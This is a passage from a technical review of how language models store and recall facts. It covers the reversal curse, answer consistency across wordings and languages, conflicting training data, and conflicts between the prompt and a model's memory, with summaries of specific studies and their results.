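The method only partly carries over to a real language model. Ma and colleagues paired real first names at random to make 100 married couples and finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on statements such as "The husband of Alice is Bob". The model never learned to name Bob's wife. Adding "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help, and the model often answered that Bob's wife was Bob. Adding "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" worked, especially when the researchers also repeated each forward fact six times. The model then named the right wife about half the time.

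Ma and colleagues correctly say that such lines add no information about who is married to whom, because any married woman is the wife of her husband. But the new line makes the model produce "Alice" after the word "wife", with "Alice's husband" in place of "Bob". This is much closer to stating the reverse fact than "The name of Alice is Alice" is.

### Order of prediction

The small networks fail because they only learn to predict the second entity from the first. If larger models fail for the same reason, they may understand that "father" and "son" are inverses and fail only because the question runs in the opposite direction from training. To distinguish this from a failure to understand inverses, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on the family relations of invented people.

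For some families, the only fact given in the training text was that A is the father of B. Answering "Who is the son of A?" requires treating "son" as the inverse of "father", but it still means going from A to B, as in the training text. "Who is the father of B?" keeps the original word but requires going from B to A. With suitable training, the models correctly answered more than 95 percent of the "son of A" questions, but they did far worse on questions that went from B to A.

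Symmetric relations provide a further check because they have no inverse word to learn. If A is a friend of B, then B is a friend of A. The models did just as badly in the reverse direction with "friend" as with "father". They didn't have this problem with people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef"). So in these models, at least, the failure came from the order of the entities, not from a failure to learn what the relations mean. Zhu and colleagues mostly report single training runs on text made from templates, and they didn't repeat the forward and reverse comparison on a pretrained model.

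### Recall that starts from names

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) found a pattern that order of prediction doesn't easily explain. They finetuned six open chat models on Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, then tested the models with both open and multiple-choice questions. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. Scores for open questions measure how many words of the right answer appear in the reply. On multiple choice, guessing would score 25.

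| Order in training | Asked for | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| Name first | Name | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description first | Description | 4.9 | 28.1 |
| Description first | Name | 86.1 | 31.4 |

Models trained on sentences that put the name before the description could identify the person from the description when given a list of names. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that models understand that the name and the description refer to the same person. But a model could also find the answer by recalling the description that follows each listed name, which is the direction it learned.

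The result in the bottom row is stranger. The model could name the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" when asked directly, but it did hardly better than chance when it had to pick the composer from four names, even though that question is easier and includes the answer. All six models behaved this way.

Lin and colleagues think this happens because models start from names when they recall facts about people. Given four names to choose from, a model tries to recall what each person is known for. This fails if its training text always put the description first, even though starting from the description would have worked. To test this explanation, the researchers asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The facts began with a name in 70 to 100 percent of cases, including for facts that the models had learned with the description first. One model wrote that Xavier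 Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies" and chose him, although the composer in its training text was Uriah Hawthorne. When asked about real celebrities, the untuned models also started from the name more than 90 percent of the time.

The habit was hard to remove. Training for 20 passes over the data instead of three left the scores near chance. Adding solved multiple-choice questions about other invented people improved scores only on questions about those people. Lin and colleagues don't know where the habit comes from, and the models they tested are several generations old.

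This is good evidence for uneven access, because the model had the fact and produced it when asked a different question. It also means that failing a multiple-choice question is weak evidence that a model hasn't stored a fact. But the result doesn't explain the reversal curse itself, because a habit of starting from names can't be why a model fails to get from a description to a name when the question contains no names.

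### Entities with two representations

Order of prediction is not the whole story either, because networks that predict from left to right can learn to reverse. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained ordinary transformers on facts about 80,000 invented entities. For 50,000 of them the networks saw every fact in both directions, and for the other 30,000 in one direction only. Each entity was a single symbol with its own vector, and had no name made of several tokens. The networks then did well on the missing reverse facts, with a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.95. (This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes first in the network's ranking, and 0.5 if it always comes second.)

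Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and trained networks on the same facts. Accuracy on the reverse questions fell to 0.0 percent, regardless of the network's depth.

They suggest that the network represents an entity in two unconnected ways. When it processes "Mary Stone" as input, its lower layers combine the two tokens into a representation of her. When it is about to produce "Mary Stone" as an answer, its upper layers build a representation suited to predicting those tokens. Ordinary training doesn't require the two representations to match. The network may therefore learn to name Mary Stone as somebody's wife but be unable to use that fact when her name appears in a question.

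A separate problem is that similar names interfere with each other during learning. Let α and β be the activations of the neurons that recognize two names, and let u and v be the changes that training calls for in the two people's representations. The representation of the first person actually changes in proportion to

|α|²u + (α·β)v.

For example, if α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), then |α|² = 2 and α·β = 1, so for every two parts of the intended change, the first person also receives one part of the change meant for the second.

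Wang and Sun tested the idea of mismatched representations by training networks to predict the next entity's internal representation, as computed by the network's own lower layers, instead of the tokens of its name. The networks could then reverse facts, though less well when they were deeper or when more people shared a name. In some deeper networks, performance dropped almost to zero once 20 people shared each first name and each surname. Adding a special layer that keeps names apart improved performance greatly. The same layer did not help an ordinary network that predicts tokens, so the mismatch seems to be the bigger obstacle.

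This fits several of the other results. Ma and colleagues' matrix also gives each entity a single vector and fails after forward training, but that network was not trained on any reversed pairs from which it could learn the rule. Berglund and colleagues included some facts in both orders, but their names were several tokens long, and their models still failed. Name length also mattered in Ma and colleagues' experiments on Llama, where their method worked nearly every time when the "names" were one-token numbers, about half the time with two tokens and 10 percent of the time with three.

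To get their networks to reverse facts about named entities, Wang and Sun had to specify where in the network an entity's representation should be. They also used a layer that keeps names apart, which relies on each name belonging to one person. A model that learns from ordinary text has to handle the same person being called Mary Stone, Mrs Stone and Tom's wife.

### Reversed text, masking and diffusion

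The obvious remedy is to train the model on each text both as written and reversed, which Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. Reversing the words turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so they also tried keeping names intact while reversing everything around them. On an artificial task where standard training scored zero, word reversal gave 95.8 percent accuracy for two-word names but only 2 percent for five-word names. Keeping names intact gave 100 percent for both.

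Golovneva and colleagues also trained models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and asked for the person's full name. Accuracy rose from zero to 99 percent when the question contained all six details from the biography, but it stayed at zero when the question gave only the date of birth. In the reversed training text, the name comes after all the other details, and the model apparently learned to predict it from all of them together. The model that could give the full name 99 percent of the time could give the surname alone only 0.3 percent of the time. The researchers explain that it needs to write the first name before it can get to the surname. Reversed text had added a second direction of recall, but this too depended on the order of the words in training.

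The gain was modest on real facts. Given the name of a celebrity's parent, a 1.4-billion-parameter model pretrained partly on reversed text could name the celebrity within ten attempts 10.4 percent of the time. A standard model trained with the same amount of computation could do so 3.9 percent of the time.

Masking is a less drastic remedy. It hides some of the words during training, and the model has to fill them in from the words on both sides. If "France" is hidden in "France's capital is Paris", the model has to predict "France" from the words that follow, including "Paris". A masked diffusion model is trained entirely this way, and it also writes text by starting with blanks and filling them in any order.

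Jeon and colleagues finetuned two diffusion models and three left-to-right models on facts stated in one direction. The table gives their accuracy in the reverse direction. The first two columns are named after the training direction, and the third covers general facts about people and things.

| Model | Type | Parent to child (%) | Child to parent (%) | General facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 48.3 | 43.7 | 81.5 |
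| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 50.0 | 54.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Left to right | 15.9 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Left to right | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | Left to right | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen-3.5-4B, the newest of the five, answered at least 99 percent of these questions correctly in the direction it had learned. So the curse still affects recent models of this size, at least for facts learned in finetuning.

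Jeon and colleagues noticed a gap in the explanation of why training on filling in blanks helps. The clue comes after the blank in "(blank)'s capital is Paris" but before it in "Paris is the capital of (blank)", so it isn't clear why practice with one would help with the other. In their analysis of a network with one layer, the support that "Paris" gives to the answer "France" is the product α × Y. Y, the strength of the stored link from Paris to France, doesn't depend on where the words are, but α, the attention from the blank to "Paris", does. Training on the first sentence strengthens Y, and this helps with the second sentence as long as the blank still attends to "Paris".

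They tested this by changing how a small network represents position. Reverse accuracy on sequences of ten tokens was 11.5 percent with a method that mixes position into the stored information itself. It rose to 43.1 percent with the method most current language models use, which affects only attention, and to 99.8 percent with a method that makes the attention scores for the two orders differ only by a constant. Forward accuracy was above 98 percent with all three methods.

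In this account, the model can use the same stored link with either word order, but only to get from Paris to France. The link from France to Paris is a separate entry in the same matrix, and masking works because it trains both links.

### Two entries for one fact

Coda-Forno and colleagues asked whether models that have learned to reverse facts store each fact once or separately for each direction. They call the entity that comes first in the training text the source and the other one the target, so in "France's capital is Paris", the source is France. They showed the models invented facts, most in both directions but some only in the forward direction, and then asked for the source in the forward-only facts.

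They compared three ways of training. Ordinary next-token prediction scored close to zero. The other two used masking. One used the older kind of masked model, which fills in blanks using the words on both sides. This was either BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, or a small network trained from scratch. The other used a left-to-right model, usually Gemma-3-4B, and gave it each sentence twice, first with blanks and then complete, so it had to work out the missing words while writing the complete version.

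| Test facts | Masked model (%) | Left-to-right model with masking (%) | Either model, source never hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The last column comes from an experiment in which the researchers hid other words but never the source, and reversal failed completely. The models had to be trained to produce this particular source while it was hidden. Seeing both entities at once was not enough, nor were thousands of reversed examples about other entities.

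Coda-Forno and colleagues found a related failure in the forward direction. They trained a masked model on forward facts, hiding the source and the relation but never the target, which the model needed to predict the source. When they then asked for the target in the same forward direction, the model got none right. It had learned to use the target to predict other words, but not to produce the target itself. The researchers point out that developers often finetune assistants only on the answers, which may have the same effect on facts that appear only in the questions.

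Ma and colleagues' experiment qualifies this result. Their Llama model learned to produce "Alice" from "Bob" about half the time, although it never had to do so during training. It did have to produce "Alice" from "Alice's husband", so the two results are compatible if the model represents that phrase much as it represents Bob.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked inside the models that could reverse facts. For 20 facts, they recorded the activations just before the model gave the missing entity, and measured the distance between the activations for each fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and in the masked model they were about as far apart as the activations for unrelated facts.

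The representations of a fact and its reverse can be far apart and still be related in a fixed way, for example if the difference between them is the same for every fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested for this by subtracting the activations for the reverse from those for the forward fact. They then trained a linear classifier to tell these differences from the differences between the forward fact and some other fact. For the left-to-right model, the classifier couldn't distinguish a reversed fact from an unrelated one. For the masked model, it mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same source. They conclude that both kinds of training produce two separate entries, one for each direction.

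This conclusion is less well supported than the behavioural results. The researchers acknowledge that the models are small and that a linear test would miss a more complicated relationship. Their two tests also give conflicting results, since the distances suggest that the left-to-right model groups facts by entity, while the classifier suggests that the masked one does. A more basic problem is that the activations are taken when the model is about to give different answers. They should differ between a model about to write "Paris" and one about to write "France", even if both answers come from the same record. Coda-Forno and colleagues reply that the activations for a fact and its reverse should at least be closer to each other than to those for unrelated facts. That is reasonable if the activations still reflect the shared record so late in the process, but they may not.

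### What this implies about storage

Changing a stored fact would be a more direct test, since editing a shared record should change the answers in both directions. Berglund and colleagues cite work by Meng and colleagues in which edits to facts in a model's weights did not carry over to the reverse direction. Wang and Sun cite a later study that found the same. The separate-pieces view predicts this, but these results don't rule out a shared record either. An edit might change only what the model retrieves when it reads "France", without changing a record that "Paris" also leads to.

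The experiments on invented facts support the narrower conclusion that a model trained on a fact in only one order usually doesn't store it in a form that lets it recall the fact in either direction. This fits the uneven-access view if the single store is like the clerk's card index. The failure can't be explained as a weak memory that a better cue would strengthen, because in Berglund and colleagues' tests the right name was no more likely than any other. The persona view adds little, since the speaker is the same in both directions.

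It is still unclear whether models learn the two directions of a famous fact separately or merge them, as the small network does with an identity bridge. The fact that Paris is the capital of France appears many times in pretraining text, in both orders, so a model would answer questions in both directions correctly either way. The difference would matter if a developer finetuned the model on the sentence "The capital of France is Lyon". A model that had learned the directions separately could then name Lyon as the capital of France and still answer "France" when asked which country has Paris as its capital.

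## Different answers to the same question: wording, language and contradictory training data

Reversing a question changes which part of a fact a model has to produce, but rewording it shouldn't change the answer. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" have the same answer, so a model that replies "Canberra" to one and "Sydney" to the other has contradicted itself. Different answers can arise because the model is uncertain, because it has stored two answers, or because two wordings that look equivalent differ slightly in meaning, and counting contradictions doesn't distinguish between these causes.

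### Measuring agreement

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia in five different wordings, and it answers "Canberra" four times and "Sydney" once. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) defines paraphrase consistency as the share of answers that match the most common one, which is 80 percent here. Another measure, pairwise consistency, is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. Five wordings form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, and the four "Canberra" answers form 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 matching pairs, so pairwise consistency is 60 percent. This is the chance that two users who happen to choose different wordings get the same answer.

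Neither figure shows that the wording caused the disagreement. Chatbots usually pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, so they can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" 60 percent of the time and "Sydney" 40 percent of the time, however the user phrases the question. Two replies to identical wording then match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and in five replies the most common answer makes up 70 percent on average. For this model, 52 percent pairwise consistency across wordings would mean that wording had no effect. A study can measure the effect of wording by how much lower agreement is across different wordings than across repeated replies to the same one.

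*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score a robot's progress from images. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 when the same instruction was repeated ten times, and 0.52 across paraphrases. *When Stability Fails* (2026) found that small changes in wording could considerably change the top 20 when models ranked genes, even if each wording gave stable results when repeated. Both papers show that wording can matter far more than random variation between runs, though neither tested factual questions.

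Most studies of factual questions use greedy decoding instead, where the model always picks the most probable token. This removes the randomness of sampling, but the model can still be uncertain. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 51 percent in one wording and 49 percent in the other. It would contradict itself under greedy decoding, although its probabilities have hardly changed. A model whose probabilities are 95 and 5 percent would also contradict itself. Sampling repeatedly from each wording would distinguish the two models.

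| Cause | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Canberra 60%, Sydney 40% | Canberra 60%, Sydney 40% |
| One stored answer, hard to reach from the second wording | Canberra 95%, others 5% | Canberra 35%, Sydney 30%, others 35% |
| Two stored answers | Canberra 95%, Sydney 5% | Canberra 5%, Sydney 95% |

When two similar questions differ in meaning, a model's correct answers to them can look just like two conflicting stored answers to one question. For example, a model should reply "Amsterdam" when asked for the capital of the Netherlands and "The Hague" when asked which city the country's government sits in. No statistic can identify such cases, so somebody has to read the questions.

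### Early results and the problem of scoring

The early evidence comes from models much smaller than today's. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced the pairwise measure and ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. They tested BERT and similar models, which fill in blanks. A consistent model should complete "Homeland originally aired on" and "Homeland premiered on" with the same network. The models chose only from plausible answers, which made the task easier, but BERT-large still had a pairwise consistency of just 61 percent. It completed 48 percent of facts correctly with the standard pattern, and 30 percent correctly with all of the patterns for that fact's relation.

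A baseline that always gives the most common answer for a relation is perfectly consistent but right only 23 percent of the time. BERT-large was more consistent on facts it got right at least once (65 percent) than on those it never got right (48 percent), which suggests that some of its contradictions were guesses. In *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022), multilingual models related to BERT were about as consistent as BERT in English, but much less consistent in other languages.

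Other early studies kept the question the same and changed the layout around it. According to *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), accuracy varied widely with capitalization, separators, spacing and the order of the options. Sclar and colleagues found swings of up to 76 percentage points from such changes. But a program usually marked the answers, either by matching a fixed pattern in the reply or by comparing the probabilities of the option letters. If the pattern only matches "(B)", a model that writes "the second one" is marked wrong even if it chose the correct option.

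Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers both with the older method and with a language model as judge. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates under the older method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. They conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring.

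However, a model's accuracy can stay stable across templates while its answers to individual questions change. When people marked a sample of the answers, only 73 percent of the questions were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. The figure was 88 percent on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, but GPT-4.1-mini, the model tested there, gets most of them wrong, and two different wrong answers count as the same result. Hua and colleagues have therefore explained most of the swings in accuracy, but not the changes on individual questions.

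Some templates also fail to tell the model what to do. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared bare prompts with prompts that state the task and list the permitted labels. A model given a film review and no instruction may go on describing the film. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, instructions raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 44 to 57 percent and cut the standard deviation across ten prompts from 14 points to less than one. Instructions didn't always help, and in news classification they often lowered accuracy when the researchers compared label probabilities. Using probes, the researchers found the information needed for the tasks in the activations under both kinds of prompt, and differences emerged mainly in the last layers. So a bare prompt may barely impair what the model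 computes but still make it harder for the model to output an answer in the right form.

### Rewording questions for newer models

Calderon and colleagues compared wordings only by overall success, whereas Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared results question by question in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They paraphrased questions from four benchmarks, checked that the meaning had not changed, and gave them to 13 models under greedy decoding. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly in the original wording, and 38.4 percent when scored by its most common result across wordings. Yet the most common result differed from the original result for 14 percent of questions, and for 30 percent, at least one wording gave a different result from the others.

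Not all of these conflicts are contradictions. The researchers sorted answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so a wrong answer to one wording and "I don't know" to another count as a conflict. Qwen3-1.7B's answers fell into more than one category for 47 percent of SimpleQA questions, but it was right only about 1 percent of the time, so most of its conflicts must have been between wrong answers and abstentions. The method also misses some real contradictions, because two different wrong names both count as incorrect. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) avoids both problems by recording which option a model chose in multiple-choice questions. Across six wordings, models chose at least two different options for 15 to 30 percent of the questions.

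Stronger models tend to answer more consistently. In the Qwen3 family, both size and thinking improved consistency. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini almost always gave the same answer when a yes-or-no question was rephrased, while Llama-3.1's answers were closer to an even split between yes and no.

Faghih and colleagues think a model that answers correctly with at least one wording probably has the knowledge and fails to retrieve it with the others. To test this, they had models paraphrase each question several times before answering. Six of seven models then gave more correct answers, but some also guessed more. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9 to 12 percent while its wrong ones rose from 40 to 68 percent, so it was right less often when it attempted an answer. GPT-4.1's results support the retrieval explanation better, because its correct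 answers rose by two percentage points with almost no additional errors.

The more wordings of a problem a model is given, the less a single correct answer shows. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models an average of 20 rewordings of each problem. On average, the share of problems a model solved in at least one wording was 75 percentage points higher than the share it solved in every wording. But random guessing among four options will almost certainly produce at least one correct answer in 21 tries. And a model with an independent 95 percent chance of solving a problem in each of 21 wordings will solve it in all of them only 34 percent of the time (0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34). Phi-4 solved 93 percent of a set of school maths problems as originally worded and 38 percent in every wording, which is close to what a small, constant error rate would produce. Greedy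 decoding doesn't rule this out, since each new wording can change an uncertain model's answer.

In an example from Thakur and colleagues, a problem states the thickness of several books and asks for the total. One rewording turned the statements into questions, such as "What is the thickness of the third book?", and Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. That reply was correct if the rewording left out measurements. A language model had checked that each rewording kept the original answer, but the researchers did not compare its decisions with human ones. When they used other models to write, check and mark the problems, the share of problems answered correctly in the original wording but incorrectly in at least one rewording fell from 46 percent to between 34 and 36 percent.

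### Producing an answer and judging it

Uncertainty can explain why a model names Canberra as Australia's capital but says "no" when asked whether Canberra is the capital. To give an answer, a model needs only to find it more likely than each alternative, but it should call the answer true only if it finds it more likely than not. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 40 percent and Sydney and Melbourne 30 percent each, it should name Canberra when asked for the capital and also judge "Canberra is the capital" to be probably false. These answers conflict, but they follow from the same probabilities. Uncertainty fails to explain the conflict only when the model is confident in both answers.

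Conversely, a model may recognize the right answer but fail to produce it, as Elhelo and colleagues' models did with some facts in multiple-choice questions. A tendency to say "yes" can look like recognition, so a fair test must also include false answers.

Models' judgements of their own answers also depend on wording. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the same set of their own answers under different prompts. Changing only the prompt moved between 4 and 9 percent of the answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8. The models also answered each question three more times. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight, all three new answers repeated the mistake. The numbers are tiny, but these repeated errors look like wrong information in the weights rather than uncertainty, and asking again would not expose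 them.

### Facts known in one language

Translation is a more drastic rewording, because the two versions of a question may have no words in common. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, tested models with 7 billion parameters on facts in 13 languages. On average, the models knew 42.5 percent of the facts in at least one language, 27.6 percent in their best language and 11.8 percent in a typical one. (Several of the models were not designed for most of these languages.)

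Matching answers can come from separate records, so Ifergan and colleagues also edited the weights to make a model give a false answer in one language, then checked whether it appeared in the others. When BLOOM, the most multilingual of the models, gave a fact correctly in one language, it also did so in a language with a different script 36 percent of the time, but edits carried over between such languages only 8.4 percent of the time. Edits spread much more between languages that share a script, such as French and Italian. This supports separate storage, although, as with reversed questions, an edit may leave a shared record unchanged.

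In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tested models on facts that the models had probably learned in only one language. They took the facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of 12 languages and translated the questions into the other 11. One such fact is that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. When GPT-4o answered a question correctly in the source language, it also answered the translated question correctly 67 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

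Hints recovered some of the missing facts. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 62 to 70 percent when the prompt named the source language, and to 76 percent when it gave the title of the article in that language. The name of a language reveals very little about the answer, so the model must have stored some of these facts but failed to retrieve them when given the translated question.

The scores are harder to interpret because a model's answers vary by chance, which is also why repeated answers need a baseline. A model with a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly in every language has no language gap, yet after getting the original right, it will answer only half of the translated questions correctly. If its chances were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions, it would score 67 percent, the same as GPT-4o. GPT-4o's chances may be spread differently, but its score alone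 doesn't establish a gap. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) attributes most of the difference between languages to chance variation in answers, and reports that the difference shrank as the researchers combined up to ten responses per question.

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, corrected for this by asking every question ten times in each language. They fit the line t = m × s, where s is the share of correct answers in the source language and t the share in the others, and used the slope m to measure transfer. A slope of 1 means no gap. On ECLeKTic, OpenAI's open models with 20 and 120 billion parameters scored 53.5 and 61 percent by Goldman and colleagues' measure, but both had a slope of about 0.82. The larger model contained more knowledge but transferred it no better. Across 20 models, including Claude Opus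 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, Bajpai and colleagues found that transfer improved clearly over time and more slowly with model size. Transfer was nearly complete on the two benchmarks that rely more on reasoning.

Much of the remaining gap is related to writing systems. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tested five open models that think before answering. After controlling for how well each model reads each language, they found that a model was 12 to 13 points more likely to answer correctly if the question's script matched that of the source language. Once they accounted for script, it made no significant difference whether the languages were related or even the same. The models did nearly all their thinking in English, so thinking in a common language doesn't remove the effect of script.

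A model may fail to recognize a name in another script. When Bandarkar and colleagues gave models the key name in its original spelling, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and by 0.5 points on other questions. Training two of the models to consider other spellings also gave modest gains. Names are therefore part of the problem, but these remedies closed only a small part of the gap.

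A fact that seems to have transferred between languages may also have appeared in the second language's training data. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) excluded this possibility by continuing to train an English model on Persian text, after deleting everything that mentioned the subjects of the test facts. It found very little transfer from English when the wrong options were chosen to be hard to rule out. Being common in the English data was necessary for a subject's facts to transfer, but not sufficient. This agrees with Howe and Wingate's finding that small models trained on English and Chinese shared little between the two languages. However, a model that has never seen the Persian spelling of a name may not link it to the English name, so it could hold the fact but be unable to retrieve it when asked in Persian.

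Other evidence suggests that the problem is access to stored facts. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), models recalled more facts when they searched their knowledge through other languages, including facts that Wikipedia covers in the language of the question. Together with Goldman and colleagues' hints, this makes it unlikely that facts learned in one language are inaccessible from others. Models seem to learn many facts under the names and spellings of one language and to recall them less reliably when asked in another.

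### When the training data disagree

The conflicts described so far involve facts with only one right answer. Training text also contains contradictions, and a model that learns both sides of one has an intra-memory conflict. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes a dataset, DynamicQA, that separates facts with a single answer from facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. Only the last two should regularly cause such conflicts. To detect them, Augenstein's group samples several answers from the model, clusters those that mean the same, and calculates the entropy of the clusters, which is higher the more evenly the answers are divided. A 60–40 split gives 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two answers. But the entropy can be the same whether a model has learned two contradictory facts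 or is guessing between two possibilities.

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, could tell these apart because they put the contradictions into the training data themselves. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half had one biography, and the rest had two that were identical except that they named different universities or employers. They trained four small models, GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B, on all the biographies, and a "clean" copy of each model without the contradictory second versions. They then gave the models prompts such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of".

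To follow the answer as it formed, they converted the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next token. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies became steadily more certain up to layer 40. After that, the clean copy settled on one answer, while the copy trained on contradictory biographies became less certain. The other three models showed the same pattern. Since the copies differed only in those biographies, the late uncertainty must come from them. Two stored answers to the same prompt can therefore make a model uncertain, so uncertainty and separate storage are not always rival explanations.

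When a model gave the second biography's answer, the researchers then tried to switch it to the first's. Some interventions changed a whole attention layer, while others changed only selected attention heads, the units that make up a layer. The researchers repeated the experiment with real subjects from DynamicQA, after training the models on both the original passages and versions with a false answer. The table gives the range of success rates across the four models.

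| Intervention | Invented people (%) | Real subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one attention layer from the clean model | 21–67 | 14–43 |
| Copy 30 selected heads from the clean model | 68–98 | 35–61 |
| Switch off 30 heads that favour the unwanted answer | 43–65 | 33–52 |
| Amplify 30 heads that favour the wanted answer | 84–99 | 48–78 |

More of the heads favoured only one of the two answers for invented people than for real subjects. Switching off just those heads worked in 67 to 99 percent of cases with invented people and 20 to 51 percent with real subjects. Real subjects have probably appeared in many other pretraining texts, which would make the components behind each answer harder to separate.

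Pham and colleagues also looked for heads that matter in most conflicts, regardless of the person involved. Changing these heads worked much less often, in 5 to 52 percent of cases with invented people and 3 to 29 percent with real subjects. The researchers suggest that separate circuits retrieve the competing facts and that the model answers with the fact whose circuit the prompt activates more strongly, with no general mechanism for settling conflicts.

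The successful interventions are weaker evidence for the separate-pieces view than they seem. The researchers chose the heads by how much they contributed to a particular answer, so amplifying them should make that answer more likely however the model stores its facts. The researchers also left out the layers' other main component, the small neural networks that earlier research linked to stored facts. The heads near the end may only pass on what those networks have already retrieved. Any model that learns both universities must also store both names, whether in one record with two entries or in two separate records. A better test would be to teach a model each version in a different style or format, then sample its answers many times in both to see whether each format reliably produces the version taught in it.

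## When the prompt contradicts what the model has learned

A context-memory conflict is a contradiction between a model's weights and its prompt, unlike the contradictions discussed so far, which lie within the weights. To create one, researchers ask a model a question on its own, such as "What is the capital of Poland?", and record the answer. They then ask again after a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and see whether the model keeps its answer, switches to London or gives a third answer. Many studies report a memorization ratio, which is the number of remembered answers divided by the total number of remembered answers and answers supplied by the prompt. If a model answers "Warsaw" 30 times, "London" 60 times and something else 10 times, the ratio is 30/90, or 33 percent. The ratio doesn't measure whether a model that answers "London" now treats the claim as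 true or is only repeating the prompt.

### When it makes sense to follow the prompt

Following the prompt can be rational, because a model's memory may be wrong or out of date. Bayes' rule applies here as it did to guesses about a text's author, and the new evidence is the passage in the prompt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's memory favours Warsaw by 99 to 1, and that the passage is 20 times as likely to exist if London is the capital as if Warsaw is. The odds become 99 to 20, or about 5 to 1 for Warsaw, so the model should keep its answer. Now suppose the question concerns an obscure fact, and memory favours one answer by only 3 to 1. Equally strong evidence against that answer makes the odds 3 to 20, or nearly 7 to 1 for the passage's answer, so by the same rule the model should switch.

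A model that weighed evidence in this way would abandon obscure facts more readily than famous ones and give more weight to an official record than to a rumour. A second, independent passage naming London would multiply the odds again, making them 99 to 400, and the model should then answer "London". A copy of the first passage would leave the odds at 99 to 20, because it adds no information. Swapping two passages or inserting a paragraph about plant cells shouldn't change the answer. If such changes do alter it, the model is not simply weighing evidence.

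The rule also assumes that the question is about the real world. If a user asks which city the passage names, the correct answer is London, however strongly the model's training favors Warsaw. If the user asks the model to ignore the passage and answer from memory, the correct answer is Warsaw, and the passage should not change it. A question that follows a false statement without such instructions could be about either the passage or the real world, which makes many of the results below hard to interpret.

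### Why the early studies disagreed

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, found that models often ignored the documents they were given. They finetuned T5, an early language model, to answer questions from retrieved documents, then replaced the answer in each document with another name. For example, they changed a document about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 to name Taiwan instead. A model finetuned on real search queries gave the substituted answer in little more than half of cases at best. It gave the original answer up to 20 percent of the time, and a model finetuned on questions about news did so up to 75 percent of the time.

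Much of this "memory" came from finetuning. For the model finetuned on search queries, the memorization ratio was 27.1 percent on new questions whose answers had appeared in the finetuning data, and 1.5 percent on questions whose answers had not. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) likewise attributes the effect almost entirely to finetuning. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how a model treats facts it learned in pretraining.

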